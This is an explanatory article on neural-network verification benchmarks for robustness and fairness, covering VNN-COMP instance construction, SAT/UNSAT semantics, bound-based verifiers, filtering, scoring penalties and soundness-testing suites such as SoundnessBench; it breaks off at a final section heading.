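# Benchmarks for fairness and robustness verification of neural networks

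## What a verification benchmark contains

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some region. Researchers compare verifiers on benchmarks, which are shared collections of networks and properties with a time limit on each proof attempt. Many benchmarks concern robustness, the requirement that a small change to an input not change the network's answer. Others concern fairness, here the requirement that an attribute such as sex or race not affect the answer.

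### The network as a function

To a verifier, a trained classifier is a function. It takes a list of numbers, the attributes of one case (the brightness of each pixel, say, or an applicant's age and income), and returns a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the answer. A network with only two labels often returns a single number, and the sign of that number settles the label. Between input and output stand layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through an activation function, most commonly the rectified linear unit:

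$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Training sets the weights. Verification begins afterwards and takes them as constants.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use an example small enough to write out in full. Their toy network makes hiring decisions from an interview score $x_1$ (1 to 5), the applicant's gender $x_2$ (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience $x_3$ (0 to 5):

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.2x_3), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0.4x_3), \quad o = 0.2h_1 - h_2$$

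An applicant gets the positive label if $o > 0$ and the negative label otherwise. A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets $o = 0.12$ and the positive label, while a man with the same score and experience gets $o = -0.48$ and the negative label.

### Instances and their three answers

In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes a property as a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which the resulting outputs must satisfy. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on the field's yearly contest, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as a network, a property of this kind and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. For example, one instance might use a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, and a bound on how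 much the pixel values may change. A benchmark might use the same classifier with a hundred images.

A verifier returns SAT, UNSAT or unknown. Newcomers easily reverse the first two because the query given to the verifier describes a violation of the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines the standard file format for such queries, calls a query satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. SAT therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while UNSAT means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. Unknown means that the verifier could not decide, usually because it ran out of time.

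Albarghouthi illustrates the reversal with the function $x + 1$, the precondition $x \le 0.1$ and the postcondition that the result be at most 1. The query is whether some $x$ satisfies both $x \le 0.1$ and $x + 1 > 1$. Since $x = 0.1$ does, the answer is SAT and the property fails. If the limit in the postcondition is raised to 1.1, the answer becomes UNSAT and the property holds.

### Robustness and fairness side by side

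Write $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives to input $x$. Local robustness at a chosen input $x_0$, in the form used by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, is the condition

$$\forall x' : \ \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x_0)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, all pixels of an image may change at once, each independently becoming lighter or darker by up to 0.1. The label must stay the same for every such combination of changes.

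For fairness, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, split the input into protected attributes $s$ and all the others, $x$. The property that most fairness verifiers check, dependency fairness, is then

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall s, s' \in S : \ f(x, s) = f(x, s')$$

The robustness formula contains a fixed input, $x_0$, and the verifier searches only its neighbourhood. The fairness formula has no fixed input, so the verifier has to consider every pair of people in the input domain who agree on everything except the protected attributes, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs. This makes fairness a global property, and verifying it usually requires reasoning about two copies of the network at once. Robustness allows small changes in all directions, whereas dependency fairness allows a protected attribute to change across its full range while the other attributes stay the same.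 Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, also define a looser pairing, ε-fairness, in which the other attributes may differ by small stated amounts, for example five years of age. ε-fairness is harder to satisfy because more pairs count as similar.

Making ε large enough to cover the whole domain does not turn a robustness verifier into a useful fairness verifier. Kim and colleagues explain that the property would then require every person in the domain to get the same label, making the classifier useless, although it would be fair. Neither the robustness formula nor the fairness formula requires correct outputs. Zhang and Sun point out, for example, that a network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output and so satisfies the fairness formula.

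### Three notions of fairness and their names

Dependency fairness is one strict reading of individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) assumes a metric that measures how alike two people are for the task at hand, and requires that the chances of each outcome differ between them by no more than that distance. In dependency fairness, the metric puts people who differ only in protected attributes at distance zero and places no constraint on any other pair.

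Group fairness compares statistics between groups. Its simplest form, demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions. If every profile in the toy hiring network were equally common, 28 of the 30 women and 22 of the 30 men would get the positive label, so the network also violates demographic parity. A network can satisfy demographic parity and still violate dependency fairness. For example, if a network turned down some women for being women and equally many men for being men, the rates would be equal, but every one of those rejections would break dependency fairness.

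*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes allowed to change too. Testing this requires a causal model of the world as well as a network. A model can pass this test and fail dependency fairness, or the reverse, as the paper's car insurance example shows. In the example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, while members of one race also tend to drive red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. A price based on colour alone passes dependency fairness automatically because race is not an input, but it fails counterfactual fairness because a different race would have changed the driver's chance of having a red car. Kusner and colleagues show that a linear regression on both colour and race is counterfactually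 fair, since the race term cancels the effect of race on colour. But that term gives two owners of red cars different prices if their races differ, which dependency fairness forbids.

Papers name these ideas inconsistently, so the formula a paper checks is a safer guide than the name it uses. Biswas and Rajan, Kim and colleagues, and Zhang and Sun all use "individual fairness" for the strict property in the formula above. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, call it "causal fairness", although their verifier needs no causal model. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness as the same decision with all other attributes held constant, which is again dependency fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rebuts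 a claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Most current verifiers work with bounds. In the hiring example, the verifier considers all women at once, with any score from 1 to 5 and any experience from 0 to 5. The sum entering $h_1$ lies between 2 and 16, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The sum entering $h_2$ lies between −1 and 1.8, a range where the ReLU has a kink, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, which are easy to carry through the remaining layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, gives these lines for a sum $z$ between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$. The upper line is $u(z - \ell)/(u - \ell)$ and the lower is $\alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At the output, Kim and colleagues get an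 interval from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and one from −0.8 to 2.368 for men. If both intervals were above zero, or both below, every pair would share a label and the proof would be complete. Both intervals contain zero, so this pass is inconclusive.

The verifier then splits the region and tries again, because the enclosing lines fit more tightly over a smaller range. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the intervals become 1.49 to 2.65 and 1.0 to 2.36, both positive, which proves fairness for 12 of the 30 pairs. A further split settles the six pairs with a score of 3. Of the remaining 12 pairs, with scores of 1 and 2, half get different labels, so no tightening of bounds can prove those six fair. This loop is called branch and bound, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of it. A verifier can also split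 on a neuron, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, by treating positive and negative sums separately, which removes the kink in each case. α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries a single pass of bounds, and only then starts splitting, processing tens of thousands of subregions at the same time on a graphics processor.

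### Soundness, completeness and the limits of testing

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. A verifier is complete if, for any network, it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Computing bounds in a single pass is sound but incomplete. Bounds that are too loose can also produce what Fukuda and colleagues call a false alarm, a supposed counterexample that does not break the property. Running the network on it is an easy way to detect this. Complete verifiers can also return unknown, because the finite time they need may be far longer than the time limit.

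Soundness proofs also tend to assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the hiring network, a man with a score of 1 and no experience has an output of exactly 0 and gets the negative label, while the matching woman gets the positive one. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, his output is about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$, which is above zero, so the violation disappears. It returns in 32-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences by building networks that detect the order and precision of operations where they run and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Strictly, a proof covers the idealised network and not the program that runs, though ordinary certificates still have value because these networks were built to deceive.

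Testing avoids this difficulty because it runs the actual program. If two matching applicants get different labels, the violation is beyond dispute. But testing tries only particular inputs, so it can't show that there are no violations unless the domain is small enough to check every case, like the 30 pairs here. If one pair in a million in a larger domain gets unequal labels, a test of 100,000 random pairs has about a 90% chance of missing all of them. A sound verifier returns UNSAT only if no such pair exists.

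### What a benchmark maker has to choose

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to choose the data, the network, the property, the input region and the scoring. The data are used for training but can also set the input ranges for verification. Biswas and Rajan, for instance, take the range of each attribute from the training data, so weekly working hours run from 1 to 100, and their verifier has to cover every combination of values within those ranges. The network largely determines how hard the instances are, since each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Albarghouthi agrees with those who hold that specifying a property is harder than verifying it. The insurance example supports this view, because the answer there depends on which notion of fairness someone specified.

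The input region may be a small box around one image, the full domain, or a part of it. Urban and colleagues can check whether a network discriminates by gender among Hispanics over 45, and can treat ZIP code as the sensitive attribute when it stands in for race. Scoring is hard because, as Ladner and colleagues note, nobody generally knows the right answer to an instance in advance, and two verifiers may contradict each other. Scoring fairness is further complicated because verifiers differ in how much they report. On the hiring network, a verifier with three possible answers would return SAT and stop, while Kim and colleagues' method would also report that at least 60 per cent of the pairs are provably fair.

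## How robustness test cases are built

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between verifiers, uses benchmarks that research groups and companies propose. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances on 553 networks. The teams that enter a verifier vote on the proposals. A benchmark that at least half of the teams choose goes into the regular track, and any other with at least one vote goes into the extended track. The 2026 vote put 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in the extended track. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Many proposers also build verifiers. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, proposed seven of that year's 30 benchmarks, one with outside collaborators.

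### The range of networks

The table shows a selection from the regular track, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. Parameters are the weights and constants that training sets.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Inputs | Parameters | Networks | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft on turns | 5 | 13,000 | 45 | 186 |
| safeNLP | classifies sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 1 | 1,080 |
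| ML4ACOPF | predicts settings for a power grid | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 9 | 69 |
| MalBeWare | classifies malware | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 3 | 150 |
| ViT | labels photographs (10 classes) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 2 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | labels photographs (100 classes) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 2 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | labels photographs (200 classes) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 1 | 200 |
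| VGG-16 | labels photographs (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 138 million | 1 | 18 |

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 instances, 15 of them in under half a minute each, but only 123 of the 200 instances on the vision transformers (ViT), which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. The input region is part of the reason, since some VGG-16 instances let only a single pixel change, though others let all 150,528 values change. The architecture also matters, because transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and such products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

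Unlike the image benchmarks, ACAS Xu has no test example at the centre of its regions. Its networks take five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and return five scores, the lowest of which determines the turn advisory. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) reports that each network has six layers of 50 neurons, 300 in all, and 13,305 parameters. The ten properties date from 2017, and each covers part of the space of possible aircraft states. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. The first verification runs took between seconds and days per instance, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a time limit of 116 seconds.

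### From a photograph to an instance

Most of the image benchmarks start from test images. The ViT benchmark is a good example because its exact settings are published. It uses two vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and weigh the patches against each other. The networks have only two and three layers because this architecture is so difficult to verify. The images come from the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs.

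The makers then set the perturbation size ε to 1/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so each of the 3,072 values can move up or down by one level, a change too small to see. Even so, the region contains up to $3^{3072}$ different image files, a number with 1,466 digits. The verifier also has to cover all the points between them, because it treats brightness as continuous.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, express robustness through a margin, which also helps to explain the next step. If $g_k(x)$ is the network's score for label $k$, and $y$ is the correct label, the margin is

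$$\mu(x) = \min_{k \neq y} \big( g_y(x) - g_k(x) \big)$$

The margin measures how far the correct label's score is above the highest score of any other label. The network is robust around the image exactly when the margin is positive everywhere in the region. We write $m$ for the smallest margin in the region.

Computing $m$ exactly is expensive, but two cheap methods enclose it. One is an attack known as projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the region, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, returns to the nearest point of the region if the step has left it, and repeats. The ViT makers allowed 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The lowest margin that the attack finds, $A$, can't be smaller than $m$, because $m$ is the minimum. The other method is a single pass of bounds, as in the hiring example of the previous section.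 It gives a number $L$ that can't be larger than $m$. So

$$L \le m \le A$$

If $A$ is zero or negative, the attack has found a counterexample, or at least a tie. If $L$ is positive, the bounds have proved robustness. The makers discarded the images in both groups and kept those with $L \le 0 < A$, which neither method can settle. They also excluded in this way the images that a network misclassifies without any perturbation, because the margin is already negative. Each of the two networks misclassifies about 40 per cent of the test images. The makers then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

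The last part of a test case is its time limit, which is 100 seconds per instance for ViT. The competition's rules cap the total of a benchmark's time limits at six hours, although the published budgets of two benchmarks exceed this. Proposers therefore have to balance the number of instances against the time for each. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds and a traffic sign benchmark has 45 instances of 480 seconds, and both add up to exactly six hours. The limits in the CORA benchmark are deliberately short, about 30 seconds on average, to reward speed. A verifier that returns "unknown" after 20 seconds may find a proof if given 480, so a solve rate means little without its time limit.

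### Choosing the perturbation size

The method for choosing ε varies between benchmarks. The traffic sign benchmark uses three images for each of three networks and tests each image at perturbation sizes of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels. In the power grid benchmark, both the perturbation size and the permitted error were adjusted according to whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. A Collins Aerospace benchmark changes between 2 and 16 sensor readings by 5 to 40 per cent in the input to a network that predicts how long an aircraft component will last.

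A larger ε makes a property less likely to hold, but it doesn't always make the answer harder to find. For any network and image, there is a smallest perturbation, $r^*$, at which the label can change. When ε is far below $r^*$, even loose bounds are enough to prove the property, and when ε is well above it, an attack usually finds a counterexample quickly. The hard instances lie close to $r^*$, particularly just below it, where the property barely holds and a verifier needs almost exact bounds to prove it. Troxell and colleagues build such instances deliberately. They compute $r^*$ with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method that treats each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice, and then set ε slightly smaller. The exact calculation is slow, which restricts the method to networks of modest size.

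Figures from another benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, are consistent with this. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, trained image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness provable. One CIFAR-10 network, trained for ε = 2/255, labels 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove 66.0 per cent to be both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. But α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the images at the smaller ε and on only 1.3 per cent at the larger. The two networks have different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ε, but it does show that benchmark makers can't rely on a larger ε to produce harder instances.

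### What a solve rate means after filtering

α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs on the ViT benchmark come to 61.5 per cent. It would be a mistake to read this as the share of photographs on which the two networks are robust, or as the share that the verifier can decide. The makers had already removed every image that an attack or a quick bound could settle, and a verifier would have scored on nearly all of those. The rate describes only the difficult remainder, and how difficult that remainder is depends on the strength of the attack and the bounds that did the filtering.

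The results of SuperSimple, a baseline Kaulen wrote for the 2026 competition, show the effect of filtering. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then a few bounding passes, and stops if these fail. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, because the makers of those benchmarks had filtered out every image whose robustness such bounds could prove. On the malware benchmark it settled 149 of 150 instances. Over the whole regular track it settled 1,551 of 3,373, though more than half of the instances it settled were in safeNLP. Ladner and colleagues conclude that a benchmark this pipeline almost completes has little value for measuring further progress. The malware benchmark can still be used to check that a verifier runs correctly on that kind of network, but not to rank the leading verifiers.

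Without filtering, most of a benchmark's six hours could go to images that every verifier resolves immediately. Troxell and colleagues point out that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly, and that the more informative cases are those where the property holds but is hard to prove.

Filtering also makes it harder to catch a verifier that wrongly declares a property proved, and solve rates don't show this problem. Once the makers have removed every image that an attack can break, hardly any known counterexamples remain. The makers of the ViT benchmark acknowledge this. In 2026 a verifier called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 ViT instances, typically in little more than a second each, and nobody had a counterexample to contradict it. To help catch such errors, the CIFAR-100 makers kept about 18 per cent of instances with known counterexamples, and the same team's SoundnessBench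 contains counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find.

### Setting the difficulty on purpose

Kaulen selected the test cases for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark by measured runtime. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 properties, 2,994 (5.0 per cent) timed out. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks. He then drew ten properties for each network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out.

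The resulting 60 instances are a deliberately skewed sample, with timeouts making up 30 per cent of the benchmark but 5 per cent of the full set. α,β-CROWN decided 95 per cent of the full set with a limit of 1,000 seconds, but only 38 of the 60 instances (63 per cent) in the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds. Unlike the makers of a filtered benchmark, Kaulen published the numbers needed to get from one figure to the other. The main weakness is that difficulty is defined by one verifier's runtime. A verifier that works differently might easily solve instances that α,β-CROWN cannot, and might fail on some in its ten-second group.

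ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, takes an existing instance and rewrites its network into a harder one that computes the same function. It works on stable neurons, those whose incoming sum keeps the same sign over the whole input region, so that a verifier needs no enclosing lines for them. One is $h_1$ in the hiring network, with an incoming sum $z$ between 2 and 16. A rewriting by hand shows the principle. For every $z$ in that range,

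$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z = 9 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 9) - \mathrm{ReLU}(9 - z)$$

The right-hand side replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones, each with an incoming sum between −7 and 7, without changing the network's output. But if a verifier encloses each new ReLU between two straight lines, its bounds don't capture how the two ReLUs cancel. At $z = 9$ the true value is 9, but the lines bound it only between 5.5 and 12.5. The verifier has to split into cases to recover the lost precision.

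Because the function stays the same, every generated instance has the same true answer as its original. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper on ReluSplitter, stresses this property, which makes the instances useful for checking a verifier's correctness as well as its speed. If an easy original has a proof, a verifier that reports a counterexample on the hard version has made a mistake. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark has 120 instances, made from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks, and includes some of the originals for comparison. Verifiers get three times as long to solve the rewritten versions. In 2026, SuperSimple settled 52 of the 120, while α,β-CROWN and a verifier called Vibecheck settled them all. The benchmark therefore distinguishes simple verifiers from strong ones, but no longer shows which of the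 two strongest is better. The networks are also artificial in one respect, since ordinary training would not be expected to produce pairs of neurons that cancel so neatly.

An older approach is to vary the architecture. In 2020, Xu, Shriver and colleagues described GDVB in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*. GDVB takes one verification problem and varies the factors that affect verifiers' performance, such as the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* used it to produce 38 networks from a single classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 1,024 neurons, then combined them with 16 properties that had different centres and radii to make 90 problems. Such an experiment can show whether a verifier performs worse on deep networks or wide ones, which is hard to tell from a collection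 of unrelated networks. However, each variant has to be trained, and it computes a different function from the original, so a known answer for the original can't be assumed to hold for the variant.

Troxell and colleagues object that ReluSplitter makes instances harder through one mechanism only, and that existing benchmarks say little about difficulty beyond how long a verifier took. They instead construct networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument, with settings that make the proof harder to find. One construction uses pairs of neurons with incoming sums

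$$z_1 = w \cdot x + b_1, \qquad z_2 = -w \cdot x + b_2$$

The two sums always total $b_1 + b_2$. If that total is positive, at least one sum is positive for every input, although either can be negative. The correct label's score is calculated by taking the larger ReLU output in each pair, then the smallest of those values across all pairs. This score is always positive and every other label scores exactly zero, so the network is robust. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately can establish only that either one might be zero, and needs further work to rule out both being zero at once. Such a network isolates one weakness, the loss of relations between neurons, while a runtime on a photograph can't. The construction alone can't show whether results on such networks predict performance on trained ones.

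### Perturbations and real change

A box around an image is convenient because it needs only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. However, it includes patterns of noise that no camera would produce, since every pixel may change independently. It also excludes ordinary changes, such as a camera movement that shifts the picture sideways by one pixel. This shift changes the values along any sharp edge by far more than 1/255, which puts the shifted picture outside the box.

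Several benchmarks in the competition try to model realistic changes to the input. The distribution-shift benchmark, from the team behind the Marabou verifier, uses slanted handwritten digits. The team trained a generative model that takes a digit and a short code for the distortion and draws the distorted digit. They then joined this model to the digit classifier to form a single network. The original image stays fixed, and the verifier searches a small ball of distortion codes around a typical one. This replaces hundreds of independent pixel changes with a few meaningful ones. Six verifiers settled all 72 instances in 2026. A proof covers only the images that the generative model draws, so if the model draws slanted digits badly, the proof is weak evidence about real slanted handwriting.

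MetaRoom covers small movements of a robot's camera indoors. Its makers start from a dense three-dimensional map of a room and compute what the camera would see as it moves slightly forwards or turns. For each pixel, they record the lowest and highest values that occur during the movement, and these limits form the input region. The movement has one dimension, but the region has 5,376, one for each pixel value, and most images in it match no camera position. A proof over the region still covers the whole movement, because the region contains every view the camera would see. A counterexample is less conclusive, since it may be an image that the camera could never record. Verifiers proved 93 of the 100 instances, but the movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera would shake in normal use.

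Sentences have no obvious equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. For the safeNLP benchmark, Marco Casadio and three colleagues chose two tasks in which an error could do harm. One is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other concerns medical queries for which a chatbot might give harmful advice. They generated variants of each sentence in the positive class, meant to keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Sentence-BERT turned each variant into a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence. The input region is the smallest box that contains all the variants of one sentence. The property requires the classifier, a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to put every point of that box in the positive class. The text of the competition report describes two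 such networks, one for each task, but its table gives a count of one.

Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 (61 per cent) contain a counterexample, even though the makers had trained the networks to resist attacks inside these boxes. A box in 30 dimensions is mostly empty space between the variants, and a counterexample there may not correspond to any sentence, so the result doesn't show that 61 per cent of the sentences have a paraphrase that fools the classifier. The proofs for the other 418 boxes cover every variant that the makers generated, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

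When the input isn't a photograph, the same question arises of whether the perturbed input could occur in practice. *Case Study* (2024), on verifying malware classifiers, criticises earlier work for concentrating on better implementations and neglecting the domain, and proposes that perturbations should be meaningful in that domain. A common technique converts a program's binary code into a greyscale image and classifies the image. Making a pixel slightly lighter changes a byte in the program, which may then not run. The power grid benchmark has a similar acknowledged limitation, in that its changes to the electrical load do not exactly match physical laws. In both cases a verifier can prove or refute the stated property, but it cannot check whether the perturbed input could occur in practice, which affects how much the result matters.

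### The missing fairness benchmark

None of the 30 benchmarks tests fairness. Ladner and colleagues print the proposers' descriptions of 23 of them, and none mentions a protected attribute. The other seven have no description yet, but names such as "adaptive cruise control" and "monotonic ACAS Xu" suggest that they test other things.

The competition includes the two main technical ingredients of dependency fairness, whole input domains and pairs of inputs, but in separate benchmarks. The cersyve benchmark covers whole domains. It contains networks that certify the safety of a control system, and the verifier has to check every state within fixed limits. Another benchmark, NN4Sys, includes properties about pairs of inputs. One of its tasks is to estimate how many records a database query will return, and a larger input must lead to a larger estimate. Verifiers for fairness also exist. The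 Vanderbilt University team behind NNV, which came fifth in the regular track, lists fairness among the properties that its latest version handles.

A verifier's rank in VNN-COMP is only indirect evidence of how well it would verify fairness. Most of the competition's points come from networks that process images or control machines, whereas a fairness query typically involves a much smaller network and a table of personal attributes. Researchers who verify fairness have had to build their own test cases, mostly from a few public datasets about people.

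## How answers are checked and verifiers are scored

When the correct answer to an instance isn't known beforehand, a SAT result is much easier to check than an UNSAT result. A verifier that returns SAT supplies a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. For UNSAT, it usually supplies only the answer, which no number of test runs can confirm.

In VNN-COMP, a verifier that reports a violation (SAT) must prove it with a valid counterexample. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept SAT if its counterexample is valid and penalise the verifier that returned UNSAT. If no verifier produces a valid counterexample, UNSAT counts as correct, even though it may be wrong.

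### Points and penalties

Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues set out, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, lost 150 for an incorrect one, and got nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, with no bonus for speed. The organisers divided each verifier's points on a benchmark by the highest total any verifier achieved on it, and multiplied by 100. The best verifier on a benchmark therefore scored 100, however many instances the benchmark had, and a verifier with a negative total scored zero. A verifier's final score was the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

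Suppose that a benchmark has 20 instances and two verifiers enter. Verifier A answers 12 correctly and returns "unknown" on the other 8, for 120 points. Verifier B answers 18 correctly, gets one wrong and leaves one undecided, for 180 − 150 = 30 points. A scores 100 and B scores 25, although B settled half as many instances again. If B had returned "unknown" in place of its wrong answer, B would have scored 100 and A 67. On average, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns

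$$10p - 150(1 - p)$$

points, which is positive only if $p$ is above 93.75 per cent. This makes guessing unattractive, as long as somebody catches the mistakes.

The penalty decided third place in 2026. On safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, answered 963 of 1,080 instances correctly, but the organisers rejected 86 of its answers. Its total of −3,270 points became a score of zero, while the SuperSimple baseline, with 823 correct answers and no errors, scored 76. NeuralSAT finished fourth overall, but would have finished third if it had returned "unknown" on the 94 instances it got wrong across the regular track.

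### Instances with known answers

Some benchmark makers avoid the problem of unknown answers by constructing instances with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this with SAT ReLU. He generated 100 random logic formulas, 50 of them satisfiable and 50 not, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true.

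The principle is easy to see if true is 1 and false is 0. The clause above fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. If the network subtracts one such neuron per clause from 1, its output reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true. But a verifier also considers inputs such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. For each variable $x$ between 0 and 1, the quantity

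$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere in between, so requiring the sum of these quantities to be at most zero leaves only true-or-false inputs. The query is then SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In 2026, four verifiers settled all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple settled 65 and got 14 wrong, which gave it a score of zero on this benchmark.

These networks are untrained and have a single hidden layer, so they can't expose bugs in a verifier's code for other kinds of layer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead plants counterexamples in trained networks. The counterexamples have to be hard to find because most verifiers begin with a quick attack. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns SAT without running the code that computes proofs.

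The researchers drew random points and gave each a random label. For half of the points, they also chose a counterexample near the edge of the surrounding box, moving every coordinate by at least 98 per cent of the permitted ε. They then trained the network to give a wrong label at the planted counterexample and the assigned label at any other input that an attack could find in the box. These aims conflict because a large lead for the wrong label makes the counterexample easier to find, so they set a target lead of only 0.01. They also trained on the results of the last 300 attacks on each point, because correcting the network for the newest attack often undid earlier corrections.

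Afterwards the researchers attacked each network again, with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points and with a separate collection of attacks called AutoAttack. They discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found, which left 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks. In two networks, they also measured the distance from planted counterexamples to the nearest correctly labelled input. The average was below 0.001, in boxes that extend 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

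The tests exposed bugs in three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tried, including α,β-CROWN, which some of them help to develop. One of the networks uses average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. For all nine of this network's hidden counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly returned UNSAT when they split on neurons. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Its code was written for pooling windows that each begin where the previous one ends, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for other layouts. The developers have since fixed the bug. Such shared code is a problem for a competition that relies on disagreements between verifiers to reveal errors, because it can lead them to the same wrong answer.

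The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which returned UNSAT for 19 of the 20 hidden counterexamples in two vision transformers. In that year's competition, Marabou had reported every instance of the ViT benchmark as robust, and no other verifier had found a counterexample to any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

The original SoundnessBench also includes instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume the answer is always SAT. Kaulen and colleagues state that every instance in the version used in the 2025 competition was SAT. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and several verifiers proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN settled 59 and got one wrong, for 440 points. Vibecheck settled 53 with no mistakes and won the benchmark with 530. Ladner and colleagues say that future competitions may use known answers as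 the ground truth, which would expose a false proof even if no verifier finds the counterexample.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

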